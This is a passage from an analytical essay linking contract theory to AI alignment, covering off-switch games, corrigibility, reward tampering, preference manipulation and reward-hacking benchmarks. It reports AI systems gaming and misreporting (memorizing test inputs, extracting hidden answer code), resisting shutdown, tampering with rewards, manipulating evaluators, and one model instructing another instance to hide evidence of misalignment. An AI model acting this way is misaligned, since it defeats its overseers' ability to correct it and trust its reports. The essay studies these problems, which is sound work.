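Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take a different idea from the same theory. When the agent's decisions matter most, economists may recommend selling the firm to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences of those decisions. The equivalent for an AI system is to reward it for the results of the whole activity as well as for its own task. In their example, a program that tags photographs on a social network could also be rewarded for the network's size, advertising revenue, employee retention and avoidance of bad publicity. When Google's software labeled Black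 people as gorillas, it probably hurt the company on all such measures. These broader measures are still proxies, though, and a harm that never becomes public may not affect any of them.

A right to decide is also of little use without information. Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A company that can replace the proxy at any time, but can't tell what its agent has been doing, has only formal authority. In their model, the principal can even benefit from staying uninformed, because an agent that expects to be overruled has less reason to learn about its surroundings. A designer should be wary of applying this result to an incomplete objective, because without supervision nobody will notice when an omitted attribute starts to fall.

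### States that nobody can describe in advance

Maskin and Tirole's 1999 result, introduced earlier, suggests that parties who can foresee their payoffs can report events after they happen instead of describing them in advance, as long as the contract heavily penalizes lying.

Suppose a delivery turns out to be worth either 100 or 60 to the buyer. Both parties can see which, but neither can prove it in court. They want the price to be 90 if the delivery is worth 100 and 50 if it is worth 60, so that the seller has a reason to do good work. A contract can achieve this in three steps.

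1. The buyer reports the value. If he says 100, he pays 90. If he says 60 and the seller accepts this, he pays 50.
2. If he says 60, the seller may challenge him. The buyer then pays a fine of 50 and gets an offer to buy at 80 instead.
3. If the buyer accepts the offer, the seller receives the fine. If he refuses, the fine goes to an outsider and the seller must pay a fine of 50 too.

A buyer who lies about a delivery worth 100 would accept the offer at 80 and lose 30, whereas telling the truth would have gained him 10. A buyer who truthfully reports 60 would refuse the offer, so the seller has no reason to challenge him. Either kind of buyer therefore tells the truth and nobody pays a fine, without the contract having to define a good delivery.

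Critics replied that such threats are hard to carry out. If the buyer refuses the offer, both sides lose money to an outsider, so they would rather tear up the contract and make a new deal. *Complexity and Renegotiation* (Segal, 1999) and *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) show that when the parties can't rule out renegotiation and the situation is complex enough, even the best contract may achieve little more than no contract. Mechanisms of this kind also assume that each side knows exactly what the other knows. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) shows that even slight doubts about this can stop the parties from reporting truthfully.

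The objection about renegotiation is weaker for AI because a designer can build a penalty into the training software and change the terms without the agent's consent, at least while the agent can't resist. But the assumption about foreseeing payoffs is harder to satisfy when the agent chooses which state arises. The customer of Tirole's research unit knew how effort affected the chance of an invention, but the designers of the boat-racing agent couldn't have assigned a sensible probability to what happened in the lagoon.

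The reports also become useless if the agent controls what the human sees. Suppose the seller can make a delivery worth 60 look like it is worth 100. The buyer sincerely reports 100 and pays 90, and the mechanism doesn't detect the deception because nobody has lied in a report. An agent that influences the person who revises its objective is a problem for the whole evaluation. Maskin and Tirole's result still supports having humans approve finished work, provided they can judge that work correctly and in time.

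### Why an uncertain agent accepts correction

So far, we have assumed that the agent lets people change its objective or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a powerful system may have to be "bought out" of its old reward, just as a contractor may demand payment before accepting new terms. Another approach is to build an agent that doesn't know exactly what people want and can learn from their corrections.

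*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's objective is to maximize the human's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the delivery agent has found a new route. It believes the route is worth 10 to the company with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, so acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the company can tell which case holds, it will allow the route if it is good and block it if it is bad, so waiting for the company's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is worth 6 more than acting at once, which gives the agent a reason to leave its off switch alone. By Theorem 1, if the human always decides correctly,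 waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

How many human mistakes the agent will tolerate depends on how unsure it is. The table assumes that the company makes the wrong decision at random with a fixed probability.

| Agent's probability that the route is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the agent acts at once |
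|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain of its objective defers only to a human who never makes a mistake (Hadfield-Menell et al., "The Off-Switch Game", Corollary 1). Not deferring can be the right behavior. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

Their Theorem 2 covers the case where the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is then

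σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the agent).

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to allow an action when it is slightly more valuable. If the human presses the switch for reasons unrelated to the action's value, responsiveness is zero and the agent has no incentive to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions are usually unrealistic. It finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

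An agent that exaggerates its uncertainty makes worse choices, so a designer can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the loss is larger when the agent has more actions to choose from. In the game, the agent's only source of information is the human's decision. If the agent could learn about the route another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

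Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to ask for human input could be evidence of how well its goals match the designer's, because a badly aligned agent loses more when it is overruled. But they warn against measuring this willingness by counting requests. An agent could ask often about matters where it expects agreement and never about the rest.

### When the agent's model of human values has a gap

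An uncertain agent needs a list of the things people might care about, and that list can be incomplete too. Suppose the delivery agent is unsure how much the company values speed and reliability, but its model doesn't include pedestrian safety. The new route improves both speed and reliability, so the agent is certain that the route is good, however the company weighs them. This is the case in the last row of the table. If the company presses the switch because the route crosses a playground, the agent assumes the company has made a mistake.

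In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzes a robot that learns about a person's preferences from her orders. If she sometimes gives poor orders, a robot that works out what she wants can do better than one that always obeys, but only by disobeying some of them. However, if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about, it continues to take suboptimal actions with positive probability however many orders it receives, because no setting of the model's weights can represent the missing preference.

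The dissertation also describes an agent that treats its written objective as evidence of the designer's true utility function. The agent infers which utility functions could have led the designer to write that objective for the setting they had in mind. An agent trained in a room without vases could then conclude that its reward is little guide to the value of vases, and avoid them. This deals with some omissions from the reward, but vases must still be among the features the agent can reason about.

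Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how one error can remove an agent's reason to obey. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky option's true value and orders the better choice. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the agent value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty agent then prefers the risky option whatever the human orders. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5 percent of the time, which adds an average loss of 2.5, more than the human can gain in the other cases.

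Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. The faulty agent expects either 2 or 54 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, so it continues. If engineers instead hard-code the agent to shut down on command, the human can order the safe option and press the switch when the agent disobeys. This yields 1 in the 90 percent of cases where the agent works properly and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9.

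The hard-coded switch fails again if the agent can avoid the situation in which the human could press it. Carey considers two remedies. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes the agent shut down even when it is working well, so it produces nothing. The second gives the agent, when it shuts down, exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce the agent's reward, but not if it would slightly increase it, for example because the agent could use the switch's hardware for something else.

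Checking the agent's model before trusting it may not reveal the error. Under one proposal, the agent follows orders for a trial period and then acts on its own only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey describes an agent that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test and then repeatedly takes the bad action.

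Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left misspecified models to future work, so Carey's examples do not contradict their theorems. Carey disagrees with them about how much a designer should rely on those theorems. He argues that an off switch is for cases where everything else has failed, and should not depend on an error-free model of human values. *Human Control* (2023) sets out four conditions under which a CIRL agent responds properly to shutdown requests. Two of them, that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed, are difficult to ensure on a busy street.

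*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that when an agent maximizes a single stream of reward, no reward function satisfies all five of the paper's criteria for *corrigibility* (roughly, accepting correction and shutdown) in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut down, which earns zero reward forever, or tamper with its reward so that it always receives more than twice the highest ordinary reward. An agent that can't tamper with its reward may still behave well, and the proof doesn't cover agents that follow several separate objectives in a fixed order of priority.

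Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even if the agent's reward, beliefs or list of actions are wrong. The agent should also have no incentive to remove the module, and preferably a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one. For the delivery robot, the module could be a radio receiver that cuts power to the motor on command. The receiver should also cut power when it loses the signal, or the robot could avoid shutdown by driving out of range.

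## Protecting the evaluation from the agent

Each remedy so far relies on information that the agent leaves intact. A company that stops its agent early has to measure true utility from time to time, and one that revises the objective has to measure how far safety has fallen. A penalty based on the proxy's correlation with true reward works only if the company has estimated that correlation correctly. In the off-switch game, the human's decision has to depend on what the action is worth. If the agent's actions change the measurements, or the people who interpret them, all these remedies can fail together.

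In the delivery example, the company switched its agent off at x = 2, when U had become as sensitive to safety as to speed. Suppose the company learns about safety from incident reports filed by the agent's own vehicles, and the reports now overstate safety by 3 units. Speed, reliability and safety then appear equal only at x = 3. The company believes it has reached (3, 3, 3), where U would be −0.15, but the actual state is (3, 3, 0) and U is −1.10, lower than before it used the agent. The company could notice the error because the reported state would require 9 units of resources and the budget is 6, but few real companies know their budgets that exactly.

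### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's terms, the boat-racing agent was only weakly strategic. It exploited the scoring rule but did not change it, and the researchers could see the boat circling. A strongly strategic system could rewrite its reward or manipulate people. If it predicted that someone was about to change its reward, it might withhold information to keep the old one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call their ideas about such systems speculative because nobody knows how, or whether, these systems will develop.

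*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* makes a similar distinction. In what Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime, the agent can't affect the evaluation. Their proved results about agents neglecting whatever the evaluation leaves out assume this regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, the agent spends some of its resources making its work harder to assess, so the evaluation covers less of it. They also assume that coverage never improves as agents become more capable, because longer and more intricate work is harder to check even if the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone.

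Wang and Huang offer two conjectures about the Campbell regime and have proved neither:

- There is a capability threshold. Below it, the agent spends everything on production. Above it, degrading the evaluation pays, and the agent spends something on that too.
- If the change at the threshold is sharp enough, there may be a range above it in which a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off. They call this a capability trap.

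They reason that an agent with few resources gains a lot from putting each extra unit into production. These gains shrink as its resources grow, until it gains more by using the next unit to degrade the evaluation.

A simple model, invented here as an illustration and not taken from their paper, shows how a threshold can arise. An agent has a budget B. It spends m on influencing the evaluation and the rest on production, which is worth √(B − m) to the principal. The agent's score is

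√(B − m) + 0.1m.

One more unit spent on production adds 1 ÷ (2√(B − m)) to the score. This gain falls to 0.1 when the agent spends 25 on production, so the agent puts everything above 25 into influence.

| Budget B | Spent on influence | Value of production | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 75 | 5 | 12.5 |

Above the threshold, a more capable agent gets a higher score but does not improve the principal's welfare. Welfare falls only if the agent's influence also does harm. If each unit of influence lowers welfare by 0.02, an agent with a budget of 100 gives the principal a welfare of 3.5, less than an honest agent with a budget of 16 would.

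The threshold depends on the shape of the returns to influence. If spending m on influence added 0.1√m to the score, the agent would spend about 1 percent of any budget on it, so there would be no threshold and production would keep growing. The conjectures therefore need evidence about how influence changes the score, which nobody has yet measured.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that their argument is incomplete, because they have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with capability. They don't mention that, in the model behind their proved results, the agent would lose by reducing coverage, because a quality that drops out of the evaluation gets less weight in the agent's own objective. The conjectures therefore need a separate payoff from manipulation, which Wang and Huang refer to but do not derive.

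In the invented model, halving the return on influence from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the threshold from 25 to 100, and with no return the agent never spends anything on influence. This suggests intervening on the return, and several proposed remedies try to remove it. They differ depending on whether the agent could change the recorded reward, people's preferences, or the cases the designer uses to judge it.

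### Changing the recorded reward

An agent might raise its score by changing the program that computes the score, the human feedback that trains this program, or the information the agent itself receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this *reward tampering*. They describe an early biological case in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center became addicted to pressing the button that stimulated it, and forgot to eat and sleep.

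Their main example is a small grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there, but the reward function mistakenly favors rocks. A user will correct the reward function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that acts optimally sets both rewards to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. With one rock and one diamond there, it receives a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0.

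Everitt and colleagues state in Claim 1 that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have tampering with its reward function as an instrumental goal, that is, as a means to more reward. They analyze diagrams whose arrows show what can affect what. If no path runs from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward it is maximizing, the agent has no such goal. They write "may" because a path shows only that the goal is possible. The grid world confirms that it can arise.

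One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans with its current reward function, even if that function may change later. The agent then gains nothing by planning to award itself higher scores. But it may still resist correction, because once corrected it would stop pursuing its current goal. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The designer can prevent this by having the agent plan as if its current reward function would also govern all its later actions. The agent then neither seeks nor avoids the user. In the example, it happens to pass the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

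However, an agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them, so it may spend time moving rocks in and then have to move them out again. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage. The result further requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on the reward function's own settings.

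Another remedy is to have the agent pursue the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating people, because its actions can't change what they would have chosen under that policy. But it may also ignore legitimate corrections. Suppose the delivery agent starts using a route across a playground and residents complain. Nobody would have complained if it had kept to its old routes, so the agent may disregard a correction prompted by the complaints.

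An agent that tries to learn the intended reward directly has a reason to seek good information and no reason to corrupt it. The off-switch game takes this approach. But the designer has to specify how people's behavior relates to their wishes, and the usual assumption that people act roughly rationally doesn't hold when the agent has tampered with their feedback. The agent may also seek information by undesirable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

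Tampering with inputs needs a separate remedy. A self-driving car rewarded based on its GPS reading could gain from a fault that makes it appear to have arrived. The designer could instead base the reward on the car's own estimate of its location, which it also needs for planning. A reading the car recognizes as false would not change this estimate. But the reward program must then interpret the estimate correctly, which is difficult if further training changes how the car represents it.

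Everitt and colleagues would rather remove the agent's incentive to tamper with the reward process than isolate or encrypt that process, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defenses. Their results concern what the agent gains under its stated objective, so they don't cover an agent that has learned a different goal in training. Removing the incentive also doesn't add what the objective leaves out. If a delivery agent's scoring program rewards only speed and reliability, the agent will still reduce safety to its minimum, even if it never tampers with the program.

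### Changing what people want

An agent can corrupt its evaluation without touching any measuring device, by changing the people who judge it. Suppose the delivery company's managers gradually came to give pedestrian safety a twentieth of its former weight. Even with accurate measurements of safety, they would then consider x = 3 about the best available state, although by their original values it is worse than having no agent.

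Micah Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study agents that can alter people's preferences. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at 100. A system that maximizes the total of his ratings as he gives them will show him the theories if it plans more than two steps ahead.

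Their Theorem 1 generalizes this to finite settings without chance events, in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and the agent can irreversibly switch the person from one to the other. Suppose the average long-run reward after the switch can be higher, by some fixed margin, than the best average without it. If the agent plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy then causes the switch, because the loss from changing the person happens once while the gain continues. If the switch loses 100 reward and then adds 1 per step, the loss is made up after about 100 further steps.

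Shortening the agent's planning horizon removes this incentive but can create another. A recommendation system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait because it brings immediate clicks, even though it later makes users distrust the recommendations. Planning further ahead may prevent this, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

The designer could instead change whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so.

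| Whose judgment the agent serves | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views, and may still reward changing the person |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up improving on that development, and may still reward influence |
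| The person at each moment, with no departure from that development | May leave the agent able to do very little |
| The person at the next step only | Loses long-term planning and still permits clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
| Every possible version, each at least as well off as without the agent | May permit only inaction |

If an agent serves the person's initial wishes, later changes of mind don't affect its score, but the person can still end up worse off. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An agent that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and remain one, and he is miserable by his later standards. The standard way of training language models from human feedback is more like serving the person's wishes at the end, because people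 compare answers after reading them. A model can therefore gain by flattering people or hiding information from them.

People use tutors and therapy chatbots partly in order to change, so Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that all influence is bad. They show that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems harmful in one story and welcome in another. The designer therefore can't derive the right rule from the model alone and has to decide which changes are acceptable.

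### Changing which cases the agent faces

A score can also rise because the agent now faces easier cases. Suppose 80 of the delivery company's 100 customers live on easy routes, where 95 percent of parcels arrive on time, and 20 live on difficult ones, where 60 percent do. The overall rate is 88 percent. If poor service drives away all the customers on difficult routes, the rate rises to 95 percent even though deliveries have not improved on any route.

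*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users or by making them more predictable. Even when the second option is available, training may never lead the system to use it. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* if it would.

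In their small test of this, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the most accurate prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the other number's variance from the error in the next. If that variance is 1, doing this every round lowers the expected error by about 0.75 per round.

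Ordinary gradient descent almost never found this strategy. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often adopted the strategy, although the performance measure had not changed. Selection favored learners that happened to make their own future easier. A designer who tests an agent under one training method therefore can't assume the result holds under another.

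In a simulated news service, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only among systems more than 60 percent accurate. This only weakly supports the idea that stronger systems influence their evaluations more, because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change users.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner between copies of the environment so that another learner gets the benefits of its influence. Swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the normal level in their small tests, except in some cases with small populations. It did not work well in the news simulation. It also requires that the copies don't affect one another, which may be hard to arrange with real users who talk to each other.

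A simpler option for the delivery company is to keep scoring the agent on the original 100 customers and count those who leave as failures. Driving customers away would then lower the rate from 88 to 76 percent, but the agent would also be penalized when customers leave for unrelated reasons. Krueger and colleagues also warn that removing the incentive for a behavior does not prohibit it. An agent with no reason to drive customers away may still do so by accident.

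### Score gaming in current models

Researchers now regularly find language-model agents exploiting their evaluations. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time the task takes a human. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

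| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, though it notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. METR relied partly on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

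One sign of gaming is that an agent scores higher on tests it can see than on tests it can't. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query.

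Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. One supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The gap's 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, according to the paper's text, while the abstract gives 28 points for the gap in general. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close it.

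*Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, because an honest attempt can contain mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as hacking. The monitor in *Countdown-Code* checks for more specific signs, such as values copied from the visible tests or a function that always returns the answer those tests expect. The paper calculates the hacking rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests. If 20 of 100 solutions pass and 5 of those cheated, the rate is 25 percent, not 5 percent. Counting all solutions would give a model that failed every test a hacking rate of zero, which would make it look perfectly honest.

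*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks where they could skip checks, infer answers from nearby data or tamper with functions used in the evaluation. The rate of these exploits ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Simple changes to make the environment harder to exploit cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, without reducing task success, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. In 72 percent of hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit. Reading that reasoning can therefore help, but it would have missed more than a quarter of the cases.

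The evidence on capability doesn't clearly support Wang and Huang's conjectures. Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, and *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models. However, it could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks, and models that rarely hacked the standard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* hacked harder versions more often. *EvilGenie* also found far more hacking on ambiguous problems, though it had only nine of them. Most of these cases involve exploiting a fixed test, so they are little help in predicting when an agent would begin to benefit from degrading the evaluation itself. There are some signs of this more serious behavior, though. According to METR, the incidents that OpenAI reported with GPT-5.6 Sol include attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

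A low rate of detected cheating can be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported incidents. If later models showed much less misbehavior, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A designer can guard against this by testing the monitor on planted exploits, as well as counting what it finds in ordinary use.

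Held-out tests also stop being independent once a designer uses them to choose between versions of an agent. In SpecBench, the coding agent Codex had its largest gap under a method that kept whichever program scored best on the visible tests. Another agent, OpenCode, did better with that method than with a broader search. If the delivery company picks the version with the best safety audit, it is optimizing for the audit too. It therefore needs a further audit that plays no part in training or selection, carried out by people who don't depend on the agent's reports.

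## Filling the gaps from norms, law and written principles

Independent audits can look only for harms that somebody has thought of. Employers cannot foresee every harm either, yet they manage with contracts that specify very little. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that law, customs and shared expectations supply terms the parties never wrote. Their main proposal is to build AI agents that can also use these laws, customs and expectations, and they conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI with human values will require this ability.

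### Implied terms

Lawyers call such an unwritten term an *implied term*. In the earlier example, an implied term makes the worker who carries boxes liable for breaking a vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases. Both sides could predict this when they signed. Her employer could leave vases out of the contract because he expected her to work out that she should avoid them. She could sign because she expected only reasonable duties, such as avoiding breakage, and not a duty to finish the job if he locked her out.

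The right term depends on the circumstances, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show by varying the case. The worker may have a deadline that she can't meet without knocking over the vase. The boxes may contain equipment that trauma patients need urgently, while nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. No simple rule about avoiding damage handles all of these cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the agent to learn to predict how a community would judge an act in its context. They think building a particular community's norms into the agent is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

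Learning a group's norms differs from learning one person's preferences, because norms emerge from how the group's members behave and respond to one another. A customer in a hurry may want the delivery robot to cut across a playground, but the neighborhood may not accept it.

### Giving the prediction weight

Correctly predicting that people would condemn an action changes the agent's behavior only if its objective also penalizes that action. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each box it moves, and going straight through the vase lets it move 2 more boxes. Let p be the probability that the community would judge this wrongful, and w the weight the robot's objective gives to such a judgment. The robot's net gain from breaking the vase is 2 − wp.

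| Situation | p | w | Net gain from breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room | 0.95 | 10 | −7.5 |
| Urgent medical equipment in the boxes | 0.05 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary room, little weight on the judgment | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |

In the last row, the robot correctly predicts that people would object but breaks the vase anyway, so a designer has to test what an agent does as well as what it can predict.

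People follow norms partly because of outside penalties, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think are hard to transfer to AI. But people also feel guilt and shame at judgments they only imagine. Even very young children criticize others for breaking the arbitrary rules of a game they have just learned. Adam Smith described people as viewing their own conduct through the eyes of an impartial spectator. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a natural counterpart in an agent whose objective assigns a loss to acts it predicts people would judge wrongful.

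The designer should base p on what people would think of the act if they knew everything. If p is instead the probability that somebody actually punishes the act, the agent gains by hiding what it does. If only one breakage in ten comes to light, for example, wp in the ordinary room falls from 9.5 to 0.95, and the robot breaks the vase.

The loss must also grow with the harm. In the delivery example, where the company rewards only speed and reliability, the best state, (2, 2, 2), scores 4 and the disastrous state, (6, 6, −6), scores 12. If the company subtracts 5 for anything people would certainly condemn, the disastrous state still scores 7, so the agent still prefers it to the best state. The probability that people would condemn an act isn't enough to set the loss, because it can be close to 1 for both a rude act and a lethal one.

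### Guiding principles between firms

Firms with long-term contracts rely on both outside pressure and conscience. In a *relational contract*, each side keeps to informal understandings because it values its reputation and future business. Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, doubt that this is always enough, because a large shock may make opportunism worth more than the relationship, and the parties may disagree about what response is fair. Frydlinger and Hart propose writing widely accepted social norms into the formal contract as *guiding principles*, which both sides apply to situations the contract doesn't cover. They concentrate on loyalty, which means treating the other side's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, and equity, which means sharing resources and risks proportionately.

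In Frydlinger and Hart's example, a health authority pays a group of doctors to look after hospital patients. The group's workload grows when fewer family practitioners care for their own patients in the hospital. Suppose the extra work costs the doctors 100, and the authority could remove the burden by spending 60 on more staff. If each side considers only itself, the authority concedes nothing and the doctors feel entitled to a full concession. Frydlinger and Hart assume that aggrieved parties retaliate by *shading*, which means performing worse in ways the contract can't prevent. In the table, shading costs the authority half of what the doctors feel it has denied them.

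| | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| Concession the authority considers fair | 0% | 40% |
| Concession the doctors consider fair | 100% | 80% |
| Authority's loss, including shading | 50 | 44 |
| Doctors' loss | 100 | 60 |

Both sides do better with the principles, although they still disagree. In theory, the doctors could pay the authority to hire the staff, but people resent paying for something they feel entitled to.

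The result depends on the assumption that writing the principles into the contract makes each side give more weight to the other's interests. Frydlinger and Hart describe cases in which this approach succeeded, including the one behind this example, but Frydlinger helped develop the approach and so isn't neutral.

In the model, the threat of shading still gives each side some reason to be fair. The principles rely on most people already being inclined to follow social norms, which is why Frydlinger and Hart say that a contract "activates" them. An AI agent has no such inclination unless training has produced one, so a written principle may affect its behavior less.

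### Written principles for AI models

AI companies write down principles for their models too, and use training to give them effect. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has its Model Spec. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, summarize how training on a constitution works:

1. The model writes answers, and then critiques and revises them by the standards of the constitution.
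2. Developers train the model on the revised answers.
3. They sample new answers, evaluate these against the constitution, and use the results to train a reward model.
4. The reward model then guides reinforcement learning.

The written principles therefore reach the agent partly through a learned reward, which can contain errors like any other.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes the Model Spec that OpenAI published in February 2025. The spec has 50 principles, including a *chain of command* for conflicting instructions. According to the paper, the model obeys the platform first, then the developer, then the user, and finally the document's other guidelines.

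In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that text alone can't reliably guide a model in unforeseen cases. Suppose a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts is a compromise. The instruction doesn't specify which of these counts as help, so the model relies on patterns in its training data and may respond differently next time. Adding "but be safe" after an accident might make it refuse to give any medical advice. Law is also text, but it comes with precedents, defined roles and procedures for interpretation.

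This criticism applies most strongly to short principles. Edelman and colleagues describe such documents as having no structure, which overlooks the chain of command. But a chain of command ranks the people who give instructions and doesn't explain what it means to help a student.

Edelman and colleagues recommend *thick models of value*, which represent a value together with its reasons and its connections to other values. One method, Moral Graph Elicitation, asks people what they would pay attention to in a difficult case, such as choosing how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people who first cited the Bible went on to mention giving her opportunities to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and an algorithm combines their judgments. In a representative sample of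 Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This suggests that people would accept the procedure, but the study did not test an agent trained on the result. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

### Simulating an agreement

Levine and colleagues want an agent to approximate what the affected people would agree to. Actual negotiation is usually too slow, so the agent can simulate it. When the situation is familiar or the stakes are low, it can follow a simple rule instead. The agent can also interpret a rule by its purpose, as people do. A sign reading "emergency vehicles only" may allow a private car carrying medical staff and may exclude an ambulance whose driver is making a social visit.

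One way to score an agreement is to multiply everyone's gains from it. If two people gain 5 each, the product is 25, but if one gains 9 and the other 1, the product is only 9, even though the total gain is the same. This measure favors agreements that benefit everyone. The agent chooses the method of reasoning with the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses.

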